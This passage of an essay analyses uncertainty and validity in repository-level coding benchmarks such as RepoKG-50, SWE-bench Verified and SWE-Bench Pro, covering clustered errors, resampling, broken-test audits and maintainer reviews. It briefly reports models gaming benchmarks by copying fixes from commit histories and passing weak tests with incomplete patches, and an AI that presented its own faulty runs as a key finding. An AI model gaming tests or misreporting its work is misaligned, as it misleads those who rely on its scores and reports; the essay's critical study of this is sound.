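SE = √(D₁² + D₂² + …) / n,

with one D for each repository: the number of tasks solved there minus the number expected at the overall rate. At 49.8%, the parcel package's 17 tasks should yield about 8.5 solutions. If SemanticForge solves 12 of them, D is 3.5, and the package adds about 12 to the sum.

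The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller's clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10. RepoKG-50 has nearly the same group size as DROP, but questions about one short text are probably more alike than tasks from one codebase. If the correlation between tasks from the same repository were ρ = 0.1, RepoKG-50's ratio would be 1.6. A free software library, *evalci* (2026), calculates the clustered standard error from a table of results.

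### RepoKG-50's intervals are too narrow

Zhang and colleagues give 95% intervals for SemanticForge's score on each of the five groups of repositories. The intervals range from ±2.1 to ±2.5 points and average ±2.3. But a fifth of the test set is 170 tasks, and with one pass or fail per task, 170 independent tasks give an interval of about ±7.5 points. An interval of ±2.3 would require about 1,800 independent tasks per group, more than twice as many as in the whole test set. The ±1.1 reported for the average of the five groups would require about 7,900, more than the 4,250 in the entire benchmark.

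A mislabelled column wouldn't explain this, because even if the figures were standard errors instead of 95% intervals, the value for 170 tasks would be 3.8 points. Testing on every task in a group, including the training tasks, would give an average of 850 tasks and an interval of ±3.4 points.

Repeated attempts are a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues also report Pass@10, so they probably ran at least ten attempts per task. Ten attempts at each of 170 tasks make 1,700 results, and treating those as independent gives ±2.4 points, almost exactly the reported figure. They don't explain how they counted attempts, so this is a guess.

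If the guess is right, the intervals are still wrong, because several attempts at one task aren't independent, as Miller points out. Repeating tasks averages out the luck in a system's attempts but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark includes, and the second kind is considerable here. If SemanticForge had a 50% chance on every task, it would solve 99.9% of them at least once in ten attempts. Its Pass@10 is 79.3%, so there must be many tasks it almost never solves.

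If task difficulties are spread so that they roughly reproduce the reported Pass@1, Pass@5 and Pass@10, ten attempts at one task give about as much information as single attempts at 1.7 independent tasks. Each group's interval would then be about ±5.8 points, before any correction for shared repositories. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) similarly found that when language models judged the same item ten times, the ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

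With intervals this wide, the differences between groups are too small to interpret. SemanticForge lost 2.8 points on system utilities and 5.7 on web frameworks when the planner hadn't trained on them, but chance alone could easily produce the difference between those two losses.

### Resampling tasks or resampling repositories

Zhang and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing results. Each of their 1,000 resamples kept the same number of results from each repository. For the parcel package, each resample draws 17 results at random from its 17 test tasks, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The other 49 repositories are resampled the same way, and the spread of the 1,000 resulting scores gives the interval.

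Every resample includes all 50 repositories, so the interval describes how the score would vary with other tasks from the same 50 projects. The paper cites these intervals as evidence of "robustness across different repository samples", but they can't show how the score would vary with other repositories.

Generalizing a score to other repositories requires resampling whole repositories. Each resample draws 50 repositories with replacement from the benchmark's 50, so the parcel package might appear twice, with all 17 of its results each time, or not at all. With ρ = 0.1, RepoKG-50 would have an interval of about ±3.2 points when resampling tasks within fixed repositories and about ±5.4 when resampling repositories.

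Some recent benchmarks already resample in this way. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether models notice missing details in research plans, resamples whole GitHub repositories and uses the same resample for both models in a comparison. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

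Even the wider interval depends on the 50 repositories resembling a random sample of the projects someone cares about, but RepoKG-50's builders chose well-tested, well-documented ones. Resampling also can't undo the effect of the stratified split. SemanticForge's planner trained on all 50 projects, so the ±5.4 points applies to other repositories only if the planner has trained on them too.

### Averages over tasks and over repositories

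Few benchmarks divide their tasks among repositories as evenly as RepoKG-50 appears to. In SWE-bench Verified, the web framework Django accounts for 231 of the 500 tasks (46%), according to a count in *SWE-ABS* (2026). The mathematics library SymPy has 75, the plotting library seaborn has two, and the web framework Flask has one.

The usual score is an average over tasks, so Django has nearly as much influence as the other 11 repositories together. An average over repositories calculates a solve rate for each project first and gives every project the same weight. The two can rank systems differently, as in this made-up example:

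| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Django (231 tasks) | 85% | 70% |
| Each of the other 11 repositories (269 tasks in total) | 60% | 70% |
| **Average over tasks** | **71.6%** | **70.0%** |
| **Average over repositories** | **62.1%** | **70.0%** |

System A is better on Django, and system B is better on the other 11 projects. A has a slightly higher average over tasks because the benchmark's builders happened to collect so many Django issues.

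An average over repositories gives a project with very few tasks the same weight as any other, even though its solve rate is very noisy. SWE-bench Verified has only one Flask task, and solving it raises a system's average over repositories by 8.3 points but its average over tasks by 0.2. Publishing the results for each repository lets readers calculate both averages and see when one small project is responsible for the difference.

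Deng and colleagues reduced the problem in SWE-Bench Pro by taking 50 to 100 tasks from each repository, so that a model can't gain much by being especially good at one of them. No repository makes up more than 14% of the 731 public tasks. The two averages should therefore be much closer together than on SWE-bench Verified.

Spreading tasks evenly across repositories also increases the effective number of tasks. When repositories differ in size, m in the design effect becomes the average number of tasks per repository, weighted by each repository's number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified this weighted average is 129, compared with a plain average of 42, because a randomly chosen task probably comes from a large repository. The table assumes ρ = 0.1 throughout.

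| Test set | Tasks | Repositories | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoKG-50 | 850 | 50 | 327 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | 11 | about 95 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 36 |

The effective number of 36 applies to predicting performance on a new Python project, because the 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, and nearly half come from one of them. At a score of 80%, the interval for that prediction would be about ±13 points, compared with ±3.5 if the tasks were independent. For a statement about those 12 projects alone, 36 would be far too low. The true ρ for SWE-bench Verified may be lower than 0.1, and any estimate of it from so few repositories would be rough.

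### Comparing two systems

A difference between two systems can be much more certain than either score, provided that both attempted the same tasks. A hard task tends to lower both scores, and a hard repository does the same, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two systems' results on the same tasks. If the systems had attempted separate sets of tasks, r would be 0 and the last term would vanish.

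SemanticForge solved about 423 of RepoKG-50's test tasks, and CodePlan solved about 360. The paper doesn't report how many tasks both solved. If both solved 300, then SemanticForge alone solved 123 and CodePlan alone solved 60. In that case, the correlation r between their results is about 0.58, and the 7.4-point difference between their scores has an interval of ±3.1 points. An unpaired comparison would give ±4.7 points.

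Even in a paired comparison, the differences between two systems' results can be correlated within a repository, because a knowledge graph may help more in some projects than in others. If that correlation (ρ) were 0.1, the interval would widen to about ±5.0 points. SemanticForge would still be clearly ahead, so sampling error is a weaker objection to its lead than the doubts about the reimplemented CodePlan.

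Zhang and colleagues did use paired tests, and the significance they report (p < 0.001) is plausible. Their effect sizes are not, at least for single pass-or-fail results. They use Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and report values from 0.82 to 1.47. On one task, the difference between two systems can only be 1, 0 or −1. For a lead of δ (as a fraction), d is largest when the weaker system never solves a task that the stronger one fails, and then

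d = √(δ / (1 − δ)).

For the lead over CodePlan, where δ = 0.075, d can be at most 0.28. For the largest lead, 20 points over StarCoder-15B, d can be at most 0.50. A d of 0.82 would require a lead of at least 40 points, and 1.47 would require 68.

The team may have calculated d from averages, which vary less than single results. Using each repository's average score, for example, would multiply d by about four if the 17 tasks in each repository were independent. Averaging repeated attempts would also raise it. But a large d for averages doesn't mean a large gain on a typical task, so it can't support the paper's claim of "large practical significance". The plain difference of 7.5 points is more informative.

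An agent's score also varies between runs on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds, and found that the same agent's Pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A 2-point gain based on one run of each system may therefore be due to chance. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't make the benchmark's 12 repositories more representative.

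### The luck of the leader

The top system on a leaderboard of many systems probably owes part of its score to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew 268 results from the 500 tasks, ranked all the systems again, and measured how far each draw's winner scored above its own result on the full benchmark. Scaled to 500 tasks, the excess was 0.9 points. Subtracting this excess lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%.

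That correction is small, but so are the leads. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the leading tier, meaning that the systems' plausible ranks overlap.

Xu and colleagues also compared three ways of resampling. The correction was similar for all three: 1.12 points when they ignored repositories, 1.20 when they kept the mix of repositories roughly fixed, and 1.16 when they resampled whole repositories. The leading tier, however, shrank from 13 systems to 12 and then to 4. The drop to 4 is surprising, because resampling whole repositories might be expected to make the ranking less certain. I wouldn't conclude from it that the top four are really ahead, because with only 12 repositories, the ranking in each draw depends heavily on how often Django appears. They treat whole-repository resampling as a stress test.

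### More tasks or more repositories

Adding tasks from the same repositories has limited value, because the tasks from one repository never give more precision than 1/ρ independent tasks, or ten when ρ = 0.1. If Zhang and colleagues had used all 4,250 tasks for testing, the interval would have narrowed only from ±5.4 points to ±4.6. Using 850 tasks from 425 repositories, two from each, would have given ±3.5.

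In Miller's example of planning a benchmark, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires about 969 independent questions. With 17 tasks per repository and a ρ of 0.1 for the differences, the benchmark would need about 2,500 tasks from 148 repositories. With two tasks per repository and the same ρ, about 1,070 tasks would be enough, but they would have to come from more than 500 repositories.

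Each new repository needs an environment in which its tests run, and professional engineers built these by hand for SWE-Bench Pro. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) automates the process, and its SWEE-Bench draws on well over 100 Python repositories, many of which supply only two or three tasks. Spreading a fixed number of tasks across many repositories supports a claim about unfamiliar projects better than taking another 50 tasks from Django.

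## How far do passing tests carry over to real development work?

An error bar describes how much a score might change with other tasks or repositories. It doesn't cover mistakes in the grading, or the difference between a benchmark task and ordinary work. Suppose a team reads that a system solves 50% of a benchmark and expects it to handle half of the requests in the team's backlog. That expectation rests on four assumptions:

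1. The tests pass correct changes and fail incorrect ones.
2. The benchmark's tasks resemble the team's requests.
3. The benchmark's repositories resemble the team's code.
4. A correct change is a useful one.

### Tests that fail good changes or pass bad ones

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and sorted the faulty tasks into four categories. All four kinds of fault could occur in the parcel task, whose instruction is "Quotes for parcels heavier than 30 kg should raise a ShippingError."

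| Fault | How it might look in the parcel task | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test requires one exact error message, which the instruction doesn't give | Correct changes fail |
| Underspecified instruction | The tests also expect an error for negative weights | Correct changes fail |
| Low-coverage test | The only new test asks for a 31 kg quote, so a limit of 30.9 kg passes | Wrong changes pass |
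| Misleading instruction | The instruction asks for a ValueError, but the test expects a ShippingError | Changes that follow the instruction fail |

OpenAI published an audit of part of SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI found material flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Of the 138, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the description, and 5.1% had other problems.

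One of the faulty tasks is to show type hints in diagrams drawn by a tool in the code checker Pylint. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues used a filter for this kind of error when they built SWE-bench, but this task evidently got through. Another task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a SymPy function, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

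The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that a model had failed, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged all the original changes. But a merge is evidence that the reference solution works, and is little evidence that its tests accept other correct solutions.

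OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then also audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Coding agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the repository, and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after four and a half months, on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

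Both counts may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed low-coverage tests in particular, since these let incorrect solutions pass. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the entire set, which estimated that a model can't fairly solve 15% to 24% of the tasks. That estimate doesn't include tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

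### What an 80.3% score contains

Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro's public set, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. GPT-5 had scored 23.3% eight months earlier, and better models probably explain only part of the 57-point rise. Deng and colleagues have reported both 23.3% and 41.8% for GPT-5, so different run settings could account for as much as 18.5 points.

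The broken tasks also make the 80.3% score hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10.3 points must come from broken ones. That minimum depends on which count of broken tasks is right.

| Estimate | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum passes on broken tasks | Points of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 | 7.7 |
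| OpenAI's rounded 30% | 219 | 512 | 75 | 10.3 |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 | 14.4 |

Fable 5 probably passed more of the broken tasks than the minimum, which is calculated as if it solved every sound task. If it solved 85% of the sound tasks and 30% of all tasks are broken, it must have passed about 69% of the broken ones.

Low-coverage tests make this possible because an incomplete patch can pass them, and the benchmark then counts it as a full success. But there don't seem to be enough tasks with such tests to explain all of the passes. The agents' review put 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in this category, and the engineers put 69 (9.4%) there. Even if Fable 5 passed all of them, at least 26 of its passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', would be on tasks with other faults. Some of those tasks may also have weak tests, since the engineers could give a task several labels.

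A model can also pass an overly strict test. It may guess the expected name from similar code nearby, recall the fix from its training data, or copy it from the project's commit history. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, because they had information that the descriptions left out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories.

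### Requests written for grading

A program generated about half of RepoKG-50's tasks, and Zhang and colleagues used templates to keep the instructions clear and consistent. Real requests are often neither clear nor consistent. A customer of the parcel company might write, "You quoted me for a 40 kg box and the courier refused it." Somebody then has to work out that the code needs a weight limit, where to put it, and what should happen above it. If a request mentions a ShippingError, somebody has already done much of this work. A high score on such tasks is therefore stronger evidence that a model can carry out clear instructions than that it can handle the requests in a real backlog.

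SWE-Bench Pro starts from real code changes, but people rewrote the issues, added missing information and listed requirements based partly on the tests. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore measures how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it resolves ambiguity. They say it could be interesting to test models without the listed requirements.

Fair grading conflicts with realism here. Hidden tests are fair only if the instruction covers everything they check, so OpenAI is right to count an underspecified instruction as a fault. But developers often get underspecified requests and settle the details by asking questions, so adding the missing details to the instruction removes part of the job.

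How far a score carries over also depends on which changes the benchmark includes. Deng and colleagues' benchmark excludes very small edits, and its average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. A team whose backlog is mostly small fixes could find that mix closer to its own, despite the benchmark's faults. Neither benchmark covers work that rarely comes with a test, such as choosing a design, explaining code to a colleague or deciding that a request isn't worth doing.

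Epoch AI tested models on tasks drawn from its own staff's regular work and graded the results by the standard for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was evaluating. A test that checked only whether the experiment's code ran would have missed this mistake.

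Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard. Much of Epoch's work is research and graphic design, so these results aren't success rates for software development. But they show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on work that nobody selected for easy grading.

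### Well-tested, active repositories

RepoKG-50 accepted only active, documented projects with tests covering more than 80% of their code. This suits SemanticForge, which builds its knowledge graph partly from tests and should therefore have a nearly complete graph for these projects. Zhang and colleagues checked the graph against links that people had identified in ten repositories. It became more complete as test coverage increased from 20% to 90%, and at 80% coverage it contained 95% of the links.

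In the ablation, SemanticForge scored 42.5% without any information from test runs and 49.8% with it, which gives a rough idea of what a team with few tests might lose. The projects were well documented and actively maintained, so the loss could be larger on a neglected codebase. Poor documentation would also make the work harder for other systems, which might have to infer that the parcel package stores weights in grams.

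Data from a software company suggest that how much AI tools help can depend heavily on a repository's age. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured their output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Adopting AI tools raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups of repositories is statistically significant.

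The company's older code includes a large Ruby core from 2012, while its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. He et al. therefore can't fully separate the effects of age and technology. Still, a team with an old codebase has good reason to expect a smaller gain than average, though it can't work out how much smaller from RepoKG-50's scores.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

A project's maintainers might reject a patch even if it passes every test. To find out how often this happens, METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). They reviewed 296 patches written by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human patches. They did not know who or what had written each patch.

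For every 100 attempts by the models, about 56 patches passed the tests and the maintainers would have merged about 21, or roughly 37% of the passing patches. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. The rate for passing AI patches was about 55% of that baseline, so METR concludes that roughly half wouldn't be merged.

The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval is wide, at about ±13 points. That alone would put the relative rate anywhere from 46% to 69%. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its error bars. It also treats the patches as independent, although the five models attempted the same tasks, all from three repositories.

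Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests were too weak to catch. They rejected others for poor code quality, which functional tests don't measure. For example, if a model writes the number 30,000 directly into `quote`, the patch passes all five tests in the parcel task, but a maintainer may want it to use the conversion in `units.py` so that the limit stays correct if the package changes its unit.

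METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. The maintainers rated about 32% of attempts as more than 80% of the way to a mergeable change, so some of the rejected patches were close. But METR also told the maintainers not to reject patches for lacking new tests, which favoured the models. The most recent model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact rejection rate is a poor guide to current models.

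FrontierCode grades code partly on whether it meets the maintainers' standard for merging. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own repositories, defined what counts as mergeable there, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's figure of 29.3% for Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark's hardest set. The model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the gap reflects harder tasks as well as stricter grading, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the model's SWE-Bench Pro patches a maintainer would reject.

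### From merged changes to useful work

Even a patch that is good enough to merge may not save developers time. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. A Pass@1 score doesn't include the time developers spend writing instructions, checking results and correcting them.

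The company that He et al. studied had more success. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The increase also reflects changes that affected the whole company. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46.

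The size of that effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

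The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The extra code increased the load on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

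AI-written pull requests at the company merged at the same rate as others, but this doesn't necessarily contradict METR's result. The company's developers could correct a model's code before submitting it and again during review, while METR's maintainers saw a single unrevised attempt. Human review at the company also became less thorough, so a merge there is weaker evidence of quality. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but doesn't rule out unnoticed bugs or code that will be hard to maintain.

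He and colleagues didn't measure what the added code was worth to the company or its customers, but they do report part of its cost. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Spending per pull request therefore increased more than tenfold.

He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three major model releases, but a made-up release date in August 2025 produced as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, and the data couldn't separate that growth from improvements in the models, so it remains unclear from this study whether a model with a higher benchmark score raises output further.

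### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks can isolate the effect of a new model, because a researcher can give two models the same tasks from the same commits, run the same tests, and repeat the comparison a year later. The company study couldn't isolate that effect, even though it covered 28 months. Maintainer reviews are more realistic than tests, but they take experts' time, and METR's four maintainers disagreed with the original decision on about a third of the human patches.

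A benchmark with faulty tasks can still rank models correctly. If 30% of tasks are impossible for every model, a 10-point lead on the sound tasks becomes a 7-point lead overall, but the order stays the same. The order can change if one model has memorised more of the solutions than another, or if more of its incorrect patches pass weak tests.

METR's results suggest that large differences in test scores are more informative than small ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and the maintainers' acceptance rate also rose a lot. Claude Opus 4 passed 60, but its acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-5 passed 61, but its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. METR recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence, and doesn't advise against using them to compare models.

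Developers can also repair the faults in a public benchmark. OpenAI could audit both benchmarks because their instructions, tests and reference solutions were available, and it reports that better models now make such audits easier. Scale's revised SWE-Bench Pro has 89 fewer public tasks than the original. Since even the lower count of broken tasks was 200, Scale must have repaired the others or left them in. Cognition reports that, in its own comparison, FrontierCode's false-positive rate (how often it accepts bad solutions) is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

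RepoKG-50 hasn't had this kind of outside scrutiny. Until Zhang and colleagues release the tasks and tests, nobody else can check how many of SemanticForge's roughly 423 successes are correct changes, or how many of its failures are correct changes that the tests rejected.
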